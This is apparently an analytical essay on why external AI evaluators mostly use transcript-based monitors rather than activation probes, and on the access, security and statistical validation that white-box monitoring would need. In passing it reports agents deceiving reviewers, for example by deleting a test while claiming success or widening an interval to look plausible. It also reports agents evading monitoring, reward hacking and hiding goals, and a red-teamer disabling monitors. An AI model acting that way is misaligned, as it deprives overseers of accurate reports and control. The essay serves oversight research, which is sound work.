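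Reward hacking is probably similar. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations*, a September 2026 study by Bergen, Bhalla, Lee and colleagues, as one of the studies in which probes have shown promise at detecting it in coding environments. Reward hacking usually shows in the code, and METR's best text monitor already caught most of it. A probe could still find some of what the monitor missed or make it affordable to check every run, but most of what it detected would already be in the transcript.

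It can also be hard to tell which cases can be decided from the transcript alone. EleutherAI took 120 trivia questions, half of which a model reliably got right and half of which it reliably got wrong, and paired each with the same reply denying knowledge of the answer. Three text monitors could still tell the false denials from the true ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently because they tended to be able to answer the same questions as the model. In FAR.AI's test on politically sensitive questions, probes were very good at detecting false answers by Chinese models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had labeled the answers by reading them. A text monitor could therefore detect the false answers too, as long as it wasn't censored in the same way.

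Denamganaï's experiment compared descriptions from a natural language autoencoder with false versions that could be checked against the transcript. One false version simply replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Such changes increased the error in reproducing the original activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while rewording a description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees. The method was therefore much more sensitive to wording than to truth. The slightly lower error for true descriptions may still have been a weak signal, since the method performed at chance on random word swaps. Denamganaï did not run a text monitor on the same pairs, but someone who could read the conversation should find most of them easy to tell apart.

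For a cleaner test, Denamganaï proposes steering a model's activations while leaving the transcript unchanged, which would produce two different internal states with identical text. A text monitor could do no better than chance at telling them apart, and any advantage a white-box monitor had would have to come from the activations. The researchers would first have to confirm that steering had produced the intended state, for instance by letting the model continue and judging what it wrote. They would also have to check that the steered activations still resembled those the monitor was trained on.

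## Why outside evaluators mostly work without interpretability

No prominent outside evaluator seems to have published a full explanation of why it relies so heavily on text, but several people in the field have given partial explanations. Apollo Research says evaluators lack access. A METR researcher has written that recent misconduct by AI agents left plenty of evidence in text, and METR's founder has questioned how much investment interpretability deserves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has argued that evidence from a model's internals would convince few people. Other explanations, including security, the work of rebuilding probes and short deadlines, come mostly from academics and policy researchers.

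### Access to activations

Outside evaluators can't read a model's activations if the developer doesn't share them. Apollo Research complained about this in a May 2026 post written with the AI auditing institute AVERI. They argued that evaluators have to assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box test, and that developers should provide activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness.

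The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly argues in a brief also called *Evaluation Awareness* that METR, Apollo and CAISI lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. METR has said that some questions about alignment require deep access to a company's internal systems, but it did not specifically ask for activations.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, as the blogger Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. Without a working copy of the model, METR had no way to recompute its activations from the transcripts. Henry also searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Their absence is weak evidence about METR's preferences, since METR couldn't have done interpretability work on the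 main model anyway.

Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because METR also judged DeepSeek and Qwen models by their behaviour, even though anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. Access is also improving. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has opened its internal systems to METR researchers. If those systems include tools for reading activations and METR still works mostly from text, lack of access will no longer be a convincing explanation.

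### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful with activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn that some internal numbers could let an outsider reconstruct a model's weights. Suppose that one step in a model multiplies a vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to give $y = Wx$. An outsider who sees $x$ and $y$ for many tokens can collect them as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and solve for the weights:

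$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

If $x$ contains 8,192 numbers, 8,192 tokens are enough, as long as their vectors are linearly independent. Real layers also contain other steps, and an evaluator who receives the activations from only one layer can't do this calculation. But a developer has to think about what each combination of numbers would reveal.

Even limited access can leak information. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and that an evaluator who works with several companies could accidentally carry ideas from one to another.

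Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models. In May, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could reasonably consider this before sending METR activations from an unreleased model.

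These risks don't clearly justify withholding activations altogether. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on its know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. Activations from one layer are also not obviously more sensitive than the raw chains of thought, unredacted risk reports and information about model architecture that METR already receives, all of which could be valuable to a competitor.

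Developers may also limit access out of self-interest. According to Casper and colleagues, they have strong incentives to do so unless the law requires them to grant it. In 2021, for example, Google argued while lobbying the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

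### Rebuilding the tools for every model

A text monitor can read transcripts from any company's agent, while a probe works only with the model it was built for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues more generally that an audit that only queries a system costs less than one that examines its internals, and doesn't need updating when the developer changes how it trains the system. An auditor can therefore repeat it often and apply the same standard to many systems.

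METR clearly benefits from the flexibility of text monitors, though it has not given this as its reason for using them. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR's report on SHUSHCAST, notes that companies, third-party organisations and governments already use AI monitors. The MALT dataset contains transcripts from 21 models, and METR could use the same monitors for all of them. With probes, it would have needed activations from all 21 models and had to train and calibrate a separate probe for each.

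Some of that work is easy. Researchers can reuse the same labelled text for different models, as FAR.AI did with FIBS, and a linear probe takes little computation to train. Finding out whether a new probe works is harder, because it requires realistic examples of misconduct by the new model. An evaluator can't safely skip this step, since FAR.AI's best probe for one agent was far from the best for another. Text monitors aren't completely portable either. METR had to choose a separate alarm threshold for each pairing of monitor and agent.

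Cen and Alur were also writing about audits of AI in general, including the hiring tools covered by a New York City law. An auditor checking hundreds of such tools can't study the internals of each one. METR deals with a handful of frontier developers, so it could adapt its methods to their models if it thought the results were worth the effort. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum that won't always be enough.

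### Short evaluations and small teams

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks to test a model. In that time, an evaluator who wanted to use a probe would have to train, calibrate and test it on the new model. A natural language autoencoder would be even less practical, because it requires training two modified copies of the model. Setting up secure access also takes the developer's staff time, and Charnock and colleagues say that companies may have few people who know how to do it and that those people may be busy.

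Short deadlines probably discourage interpretability work, but METR has not given them as its reason for working without it. Deadlines also don't explain METR's choice of methods for models with public weights, which evaluators can study for as long as they like after release. For closed models, evaluators could do much of the preparation on an earlier version.

METR has some interpretability expertise. William Saunders of METR co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the computations inside a model. But one co-author isn't an interpretability team, and access alone won't provide one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, responded to the new arrangement by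 saying that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

### Evidence that a reader can check

An outside evaluator has to convince people who didn't take part in the evaluation, and a transcript is good evidence for them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, August 2026) reports on 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. The report quotes both this claim and the reasoning in which the agent mentioned removing the test, and links to the full transcript. Readers couldn't check a probe score for the same step in a comparable way. Zhang works at Transluce, which also trains activation oracles, so even an organisation with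 strong interpretability skills may choose transcripts for this kind of study.

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Greenblatt argues that evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour people can understand if it is to persuade decision-makers. He imagines a tool that reads a model's internals and flags a proposed action as having terrible consequences, which the model probably intends. Nobody can see what is wrong with the action, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that decision-makers would respond with something as drastic as withdrawing the model, even if the tool had done very well in tests. He expects the same reaction to a deception probe that gives higher scores when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape.

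This is the closest anyone who has investigated a major incident has come to giving a reason for avoiding interpretability, but the reason applies only to evidence from internals alone. Greenblatt says internals could help researchers find an input that makes the model do something obviously bad. Similarly, an evaluator could use a probe to choose 20 runs out of 10,000, read those transcripts and publish the worst. Readers wouldn't have to trust the probe, because they could judge the transcripts themselves.

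Internals can also support one interpretation of visible behaviour over another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* cites an example from one of Anthropic's system cards, in which the misconduct was already visible in the text. An agent had cheated on a task and widened a confidence interval to make its answer "look plausible" to a human reviewer. Anthropic's interpretability work found that features associated with strategic manipulation were active at the time.

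The plain-English descriptions from a natural language autoencoder are easier to read than probe scores but not necessarily easier to verify. When Claude unexpectedly answered in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the descriptions against the training data. An outside evaluator without that data would have had only the descriptions.

### Not knowing what a model believes

Another problem is that nobody can confirm what a model "really" believes. Interpretability researchers have been more open about this than evaluators. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised it in their paper on deception detectors, and the UK AI Security Institute had to deal with it in its study of lie detectors. METR has not given the problem as a reason for avoiding probes.

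Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. If researchers label 100 false replies as lies, but 20 were honest mistakes, a perfect lie detector would flag 80 and appear to have a recall of only 80%. A detector that merely recognised false statements would flag all 100 and appear perfect.

The problem is much less serious when a probe is used to detect an action. FAR.AI did not need to know what an agent believed to identify when the agent had started its hidden side task. Text monitors also have this difficulty with beliefs and motives, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

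Behavioural tests have also left METR unsure about hidden goals. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026), evaluation awareness was METR's main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated itself "Uncertain" about the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals, because artificial temptations to misbehave are less informative if the model can recognise them. Evaluators who reject interpretability because it lacks ground truth still face this uncertainty.

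### Whether text is enough for now

METR researcher David Rein gives a more direct reason to rely on text. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), he says that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left significant evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. He links to a case in which an OpenAI agent used the internet's address system to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

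In the Hugging Face case, the text monitor wasn't running. Henry quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own judgement about a hypothetical, but it is plausible because the agents discussed the attack at length. For an incident like this, turning on a text monitor would be a more obvious first step than building a probe.

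The weakness of this argument is that people can study only the incidents they have discovered. Misconduct that leaves little evidence is less likely to be discovered, so the known cases make agents look worse at hiding misconduct than they are. Some misconduct goes unnoticed for months even when it leaves plenty of evidence, as Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident did.

Text monitors may also become less effective. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported pre-release test results indicating that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also mentions an alignment failure during the institute's testing.

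Some monitoring failures don't strengthen the case for probes, though. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers, playing a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the existing monitors. An agent that can switch off a text monitor may be able to switch off a probe as well.

### Beth Barnes on priorities

In a June 2025 interview, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked METR's founder, Beth Barnes, which kinds of safety research were underrated or overrated. She called interpretability "somewhat overrated". She said that it was useful and promising in several ways, but that it already received very high investment and she wasn't sure it deserved so much.

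Barnes was talking about how the whole field divides its money and researchers, and a method can be worth using even if too many people are working on it. Her comment is therefore good evidence of METR's likely research priorities, but weaker evidence of how METR would respond if a developer offered it a well-tested probe.

Other parts of the interview help explain why METR concentrates on text. Barnes thought it was valuable for safety that models were bad at complicated reasoning unless they wrote it down. She wanted companies to read a reasonable sample of this written reasoning and keep it understandable, and she worried that new model designs might pass numbers between steps instead of words.

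Barnes also said that METR's strategy had changed because the world was doing too little about safety. METR had once imagined a system that would keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1%. By the interview, she thought it might be better to focus on basic measures that could reduce the risk from, say, 30% to 20%. Reading the chain of thought was one of those measures. Someone with these priorities might well leave interpretability until later, although Barnes didn't make that connection herself.

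One of Barnes's concerns supports looking inside models. Discussing OpenAI's decision to hide the chain of thought of its o1 model, she pointed out that if evaluators can't see a model's reasoning, a weak model and a dangerous model that pretends to be weak may produce the same test results. The simplest solution was to show evaluators the chain of thought, but that wouldn't work for a model that could plan its deception without writing anything down.

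METR does not seem to have publicly revised Barnes's judgement, and its later work fits her priorities. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring as the three main areas of work. METR intended the monitoring work to measure how well automated monitors perform and how their performance changes with scale.

### Neel Nanda's doubts about reliability

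In 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued against the idea that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. The idea is attractive because a deceptive model can easily say the right things, whereas faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda used to believe it, but he now thinks its proponents hold black-box methods to a stricter standard than interpretability.

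He gives several reasons for expecting interpretability to remain unreliable. Models can spread a concept across many neurons, and current tools miss some of what a model represents. Researchers don't know the correct explanation of a model's behaviour, so they can't easily measure how much of it they have understood. A model may also contain many odd rules that matter only in rare situations, so an auditor who has explained 99% of the model can't be sure that the remaining 1% is harmless. This makes it easier to find evidence of deception than to show that there is none. Finally, an advanced model might learn to make its computations harder to read.

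Later work supports much of this, including the tests in which agents with a natural language autoencoder usually failed to find a known hidden goal. Henry quotes Nanda's team as writing in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These include the behaviour of agents working in complex environments with long chains of thought, which are the systems METR evaluates.

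But Nanda's argument doesn't justify leaving interpretability out of an evaluation. His standard of high reliability was perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system, and he didn't expect black-box methods to meet it either. For earlier systems, he recommended combining imperfect methods that make different mistakes. Probes could be a first check that takes little compute, and other interpretability tools could suggest explanations for strange behaviour that researchers would then test in other ways. He did think chain-of-thought monitoring was probably an easier place to start, and evaluators have proceeded in roughly that order.

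Nanda took a similar position in an interview with 80,000 Hours in July 2025. Wiblin summarises Nanda's hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would give about an 81% chance of detecting a particular concept at a particular moment. That chance would be very useful in a monitor, but it is far too low to certify that a model has no dangerous intentions.

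His argument may also overstate how well black-box methods work. Developers train commercial models to seem friendly and honest, which puts much more pressure on what the models say than on their activations. Model organisms in research often lack this training. So asking a model about its goals could work better in published experiments than on commercial models, and reading its activations might be more valuable than those experiments suggest.

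### The case that black-box audits are insufficient

Casper and colleagues make the opposite case, arguing that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ ten-token prompts, so ordinary testing could easily miss a backdoor that responds to one of them. A developer that knows the tests could also correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. And an auditor that can query only the finished product may be unable to tell whether a good answer comes from the model or from a filter around it.

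Many of the advantages Casper and colleagues claim for white-box access don't involve interpretability. An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues also describe successful attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 that researchers developed using the internals of open models. These are good reasons to give auditors more access, but none of these methods requires an auditor to explain the model's activations.

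Their case for interpretability is weaker. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. If the user's politics can affect the reply $y$ only through the activations $h$, and the activations are the same for both groups, then the replies must be the same too:

$$P(h \mid \text{conservative}) = P(h \mid \text{liberal}) \;\Rightarrow\; P(y \mid \text{conservative}) = P(y \mid \text{liberal})$$

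The logic is sound, but the condition would be hard to establish. One classifier that can't tell the groups apart doesn't prove the information is absent, because another classifier might find it. A capable model that has just read "I am a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact, since it may need to answer a question about it. A classifier would then succeed whether or not the model was sycophantic, so the auditor would still have to compare the model's replies to the two kinds of user.

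The paper also dates from January 2024, before reasoning models made long chains of thought an important source of evidence. Black-box access that includes the raw reasoning now gives an evaluator much more than the input-output tests that Casper and colleagues criticised. But Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could be aware of an evaluation without saying so supports their main claim. The evidence since 2024 therefore favours them on some questions, particularly whether a model suspects a test, but the AuditBench results count against any broader claim for interpretability tools.

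### What became of Apollo's original plan

Apollo Research originally intended to use interpretability in its evaluations. In 2023 it had an evaluations group and an interpretability group, and co-founder Lee Sharkey advised the latter. Several of its researchers later helped write Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In a post of the same title announcing the paper, Apollo Research (2024) called interpretability-based evaluation "a core part of Apollo's vision". It wanted to establish how a model behaved and why.

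Apollo did produce interpretability research. *Apollo Research (org)*, which collects its publications, lists work on features inside GPT-2 and a January 2025 paper on breaking a model's weights down into simpler parts. Apollo also published its deception probes in 2025. Sharkey has since moved to the interpretability company Goodfire. His team there has continued to work on methods for breaking down weights, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*.

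Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the organization has shifted its research from evaluations for scheming to the "Science of Scheming", which studies whether and how scheming will arise in future models. Apollo still runs evaluations for frontier developers, and it is building a monitoring team and Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents in real time. The update does not list interpretability among Apollo's main efforts.

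This was probably not a judgement against interpretability, because Apollo published its request for activations only a week later. It now seems to treat interpretability as a tool evaluators need to be able to use, rather than as a separate research programme. By September, Apollo was asking for the same access as an employee and taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, as it wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing only the final version of a model would not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

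The UK AI Security Institute is a clearer exception because it tests commercial models and also studies white-box methods. Its researchers didn't need a developer's permission to build and test the Did-You-Lie probe because they used open-weight models. The probe's weak results on models trained to keep secrets gave the institute little reason to replace its text monitors. In its December report, the institute still describes the typical AI monitor as another frontier model that reads an agent's actions and reasoning.

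## What white-box monitoring by outsiders would require

An outside evaluator that wants to use a probe on a closed model would first have to agree with the developer on who will run the probe and who will see the activations. The developer could run the probe and report the scores, the evaluator could send code to run on the developer's machines, or the evaluator could work inside the company and read the activations directly.

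### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can verify | What the developer exposes | What the developer could misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the probe and reports scores | How the monitor responds to cases that the evaluator sends | Scores or alarms | Which model and probe produced the scores, how many probes it tried, and all results on real traffic |
| Evaluator's code runs on the developer's machines | The probe, the threshold and the calculations | Whatever the code returns | Where the activations came from, and whether the sample of traffic is representative |
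| Evaluator works inside with direct access | How the developer records activations and selects traffic, as well as the probe itself | Activations and much of the surrounding system | Anything missing from the records that it provides |

A developer that already monitors its agents with a probe could report the scores with almost no extra work. The evaluator could send the developer labelled cases and count the alarms, but would have to trust the developer's results on real traffic. Selective reporting would be hard to notice. If a developer tried ten probes on 50 bad cases, each with a true recall of 70% and independent errors, the best of the ten would catch about 80% of the cases on average, by luck. To prevent this, the developer could commit to one probe and one threshold before it receives any test cases. It could also give the evaluator a cryptographic hash of the probe's weights,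 a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them.

If the evaluator sends its own code, it controls the probe and knows how many versions it has tried. The developer must then ensure that the code doesn't return more information than agreed. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on one activation and 0 on all the others returns that activation, so 8,192 such probes could copy a token's entire vector at one layer of Llama 70B. The developer could limit the number of probes and return only one score per transcript. Ten thousand scores at two bytes each come to 20 kilobytes, compared with 1.3 megabytes for all the activations of a single token. But strict limits would make it harder for the evaluator to work out why a probe failed.

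The evaluator also depends on the developer to supply the activations, which might come from the wrong version of the model. As a partial check, the evaluator's code could run the recorded activations through the model's remaining layers and compare the result with a reply that the evaluator obtained through the ordinary interface. This would catch an honest mix-up, but not a developer that used the same substitute model for both the activations and the interface.

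An evaluator inside the company could trace the activations to their source, draw its own sample of traffic, and try other layers when a result looked odd. METR's embedded evaluators have tested monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, though METR has not reported reading activations there. Working inside doesn't guarantee complete records, as the Hugging Face investigation showed, and the developer may redact what the evaluator writes.

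Readers also have to trust the evaluator, since an embedded evaluator could try ten probes and report only the best. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that addresses part of this problem. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the nature of their access, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

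For routine checks, the best compromise seems to be for the evaluator to send code for the developer to run, because the evaluator controls the measurement and the developer can keep the raw activations private. Someone independent would still occasionally need access to the developer's systems to check where the activations came from.

### Data and test cases

To set a realistic threshold, the evaluator needs activations for a random sample of real traffic. For a model the size of Llama 70B, the activations for 10,000 steps of a thousand tokens each would take up about 13 terabytes for all layers, or 164 gigabytes for one layer. The developer could instead recompute the activations from saved text when the evaluator's code needs them. Either way, the sample contains customers' data, so the developer may let the evaluator's code process the sample without letting the evaluator read it. The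 developer's own staff would then have to confirm that the steps were harmless.

The evaluator also needs labelled examples of misconduct that the developer hasn't seen. A developer that had seen them could train the probe on them, which would make the probe's recall on them a poor measure of its recall on new misconduct. Transcripts of another model misbehaving aren't a good substitute, because they would test the probe on how the monitored model represents another model's actions, not its own. The evaluator has to get the monitored model itself to misbehave, for example by giving it a hidden side task, as METR and FAR.AI did. These cases are artificial, so recall on them may overstate recall on misconduct that nobody requested.

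Testing whether a probe detects hidden goals requires model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. An evaluator can build these from an open model to test a method, but to test a particular company's probe it needs versions of that company's model. The evaluator could choose the flaw and supply the training data, and the developer could do the fine-tuning on its own servers. The employees who operate the probe shouldn't know which flaw the evaluator chose. The evaluator should also measure recall at the threshold the company actually uses, because good ranking alone wasn't enough in the UK AI Security Institute's study.

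The evaluator must set the threshold on different data from the data used to measure the false-positive rate, which FAR.AI's test did not do. The evaluator has to repeat the validation whenever the developer updates the model, since Duan found that fine-tuning often degrades old probes. It should also ask whether the developer has trained the model against the probe, because such training can teach the model to represent misconduct in a way the probe doesn't detect, which lowers its score without reducing the misconduct.

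### A validation plan with numbers

The agent service described earlier runs 1,000,000 steps a month, about 100 of them bad. If its reviewers have 90 hours a month to examine alarms and each alarm takes five minutes, they can examine 1,080. If the probe catches 80 of the bad steps, the other 1,000 alarms can be false, so the probe's false-positive rate can be at most 0.1%.

The evaluator and the developer agree on the probe before they see any results. They then use three sets of data:

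| Data | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic from one week | 100,000 steps | Set the threshold |
| Real traffic from a later week | 100,000 steps | Measure the false-positive rate |
| The evaluator's secret test cases | 50 or 500 bad steps | Measure recall |

They set the threshold at the score that 100 of the steps from the earlier week exceed. About ten steps in that sample are probably misconduct, and some of them may be among the 100 highest-scoring steps. Someone should therefore read those 100, which takes about eight hours, and remove any misconduct before setting the threshold.

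If that threshold produces 100 false alarms in the later week, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. With only 10,000 steps and 10 false alarms, it would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At a rate of 0.18%, reviewers would face about 1,800 false alarms a month, nearly twice the budget. Both intervals assume independent errors, so the evaluator should draw its steps from as many different tasks as possible.

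Recall is harder to pin down because bad cases are scarce. If the probe catches a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The results for 50 and 500 cases are very different:

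| Share of bad cases caught | 95% interval with 50 cases | 95% interval with 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% to 63% | 46% to 54% |
| 80% | 67% to 89% | 76% to 83% |
| 96% | 87% to 99% | 94% to 97% |

A probe that catches 40 of 50 cases might therefore miss from 11 to 33 of the 100 bad steps in an average month. If it catches 400 of 500, the range narrows to between 17 and 24. An evaluator that had set a minimum recall of 70% in advance could approve the probe after the larger test but not after the smaller one.

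A small test can be enough to reject a probe, though. When Gao's probe caught none of 38 cases, the upper end of the confidence interval for its detection rate was only about 9%.

Five hundred cases can also contain much less information than the number suggests. If they are variations on a few scenarios, a probe that misses one case will probably miss others like it. With $m$ cases per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same scenario, the effective number of cases is

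$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 500 cases come from 20 scenarios, with 25 cases each and a correlation of 0.3 within each scenario, the effective sample size is about 61. Writing 250 scenarios and running each twice would be better, because it raises the effective sample size to about 385. FAR.AI's 700 SHADE-Arena runs per agent came from only 14 scenarios, so its recall figures may be less precise than the number of runs suggests.

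The evaluator should run a text monitor on the same cases as the probe, giving it the raw chain of thought if available. If adding the probe raises recall from 80% to 85%, it catches 25 more cases out of 500, but only two or three more out of 50, which could easily be luck.

After a model update, the evaluator can rerun the old cases, but the developer may have seen them by then. The evaluator could hold back 100 new cases for each update. If the probe caught 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to detect a large drop but not a small one.

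### Secure access and its costs

Developers withhold activations partly because sharing them could help someone steal or copy a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that lasts longer than it should. Some of these, such as stolen credentials, also apply to black-box testing, so refusing to share activations wouldn't remove them. The report was published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

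Hurel and colleagues rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, then match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, each assigned to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is more useful than a general argument about openness and security, because an evaluator that needs scores from one layer needs different controls from one that can download weights.

A structured interface is the most limited way to give access to internals. The evaluator sends a request, such as a transcript and a probe, and the developer's server runs an approved calculation and returns an approved result. The weights never leave the server. The developer can cap and log each evaluator's requests and close the account when the evaluation ends. However, an evaluator can use only the operations the interface supports. If it finds halfway through a short evaluation that it needs to read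 a different layer, it may have to wait for the developer's engineers to add that option.

An isolated environment gives the evaluator more freedom. The evaluator works on a machine that has access to the activations but no open connection to the outside, and the developer checks anything that leaves it. The machine could be in a supervised room at the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening to protect sensitive material. This arrangement suits exploratory work, but travel and supervision take time, and the developer may be able to see the evaluator's test cases.

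A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. In principle, the developer's model could run on the evaluator's test cases inside the enclave, which would hide each side's material from the other and release only the agreed scores. A zero-knowledge proof could address the problem of a substituted model by letting the developer prove that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the private data involved. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

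The simpler methods mainly require skilled labour. Someone has to build the interface, review the evaluator's code, supervise visits and answer questions. An evaluator that works with four developers may have to learn four systems. A longer evaluation can also delay a release, or leave the evaluator testing a version that the developer has since changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison and adopting common standards so that the two sides spend less time negotiating.

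Some argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. Most of those assessments were black-box, so they are weak evidence for white-box access in particular. But a developer that already records activations for its own probes has done part of the work, so the extra burden of letting an evaluator's code read them could be fairly small.

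### What Apollo and AVERI asked for

In their May 2026 post, Apollo Research and AVERI recommended steerable endpoints, parity with a company's internal evaluators, and a minimum standard of access. That minimum consists of the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools, and intermediate activations.

A steerable endpoint is an interface to a model whose activations the developer changes during the run. If a company has found that weakening a particular direction in the activations makes its model less likely to recognise a test, outside evaluators could run their own tests with that direction weakened. They would receive only ordinary text, so this would expose much less than sharing raw activations would. But evaluators who couldn't examine the direction would have to trust the company about what it represents, which was uncertain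 even in Anthropic's own experiments on Mythos Preview. They would therefore need to test unrelated directions as controls and, ideally, supply their own pairs of prompts for calculating new directions.

Under parity, outside evaluators would get access functionally equivalent to whatever a company's internal evaluators had used, such as activations or steering. The company could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well. The rule is sensible for companies that already do white-box tests, because they can't easily claim that the method is useless or impossible to set up. But it would require nothing of companies that do none, and could even discourage them from starting. That may be why Apollo and AVERI also asked for a minimum standard.

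One argument for giving outsiders access is that activations provide a signal that is harder for training to suppress than a model's visible output. This is plausible if training has mostly targeted the model's behaviour, but it would be less convincing if the developer had also trained the model against a probe. The case for access doesn't depend on probes being reliable, because outsiders can't find out how well a company's probes work without some access to them.

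No developer seems to have responded publicly to the specific requests for activations and steerable endpoints. The closest thing to a response came in September 2026, when leaders of frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, and OpenAI has since published principles for third-party assessments. Employee-like access may or may not include activations, since a company can give its interpretability researchers access that other employees don't have.

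Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This would also help decide which evaluators need access to activations. An evaluator can use transcripts to test a company's claim that its text monitor catches sabotage, but can't properly check a claim about a low rate of unverbalised evaluation awareness without access to the model's internals.

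### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most specific official provisions on activations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to signatories whose models pose systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models. Appendix 3.4 requires that the teams evaluating a model receive adequate access, including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The developer must consider the security risks of this access and take suitable precautions.

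Appendix 3.5 requires signatories, in addition to doing internal evaluations, to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test the model, and to give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)". Through this reference, the list in Appendix 3.4, which includes activations and gradients, also covers outside evaluators. Apollo Research says the list applies to in-house evaluators, while the Future of Life Institute (2025) says it covers external ones. The wording of Appendix 3.5 supports the institute's reading, but neither appendix gives outsiders an automatic right to activations, because the list applies only "as appropriate".

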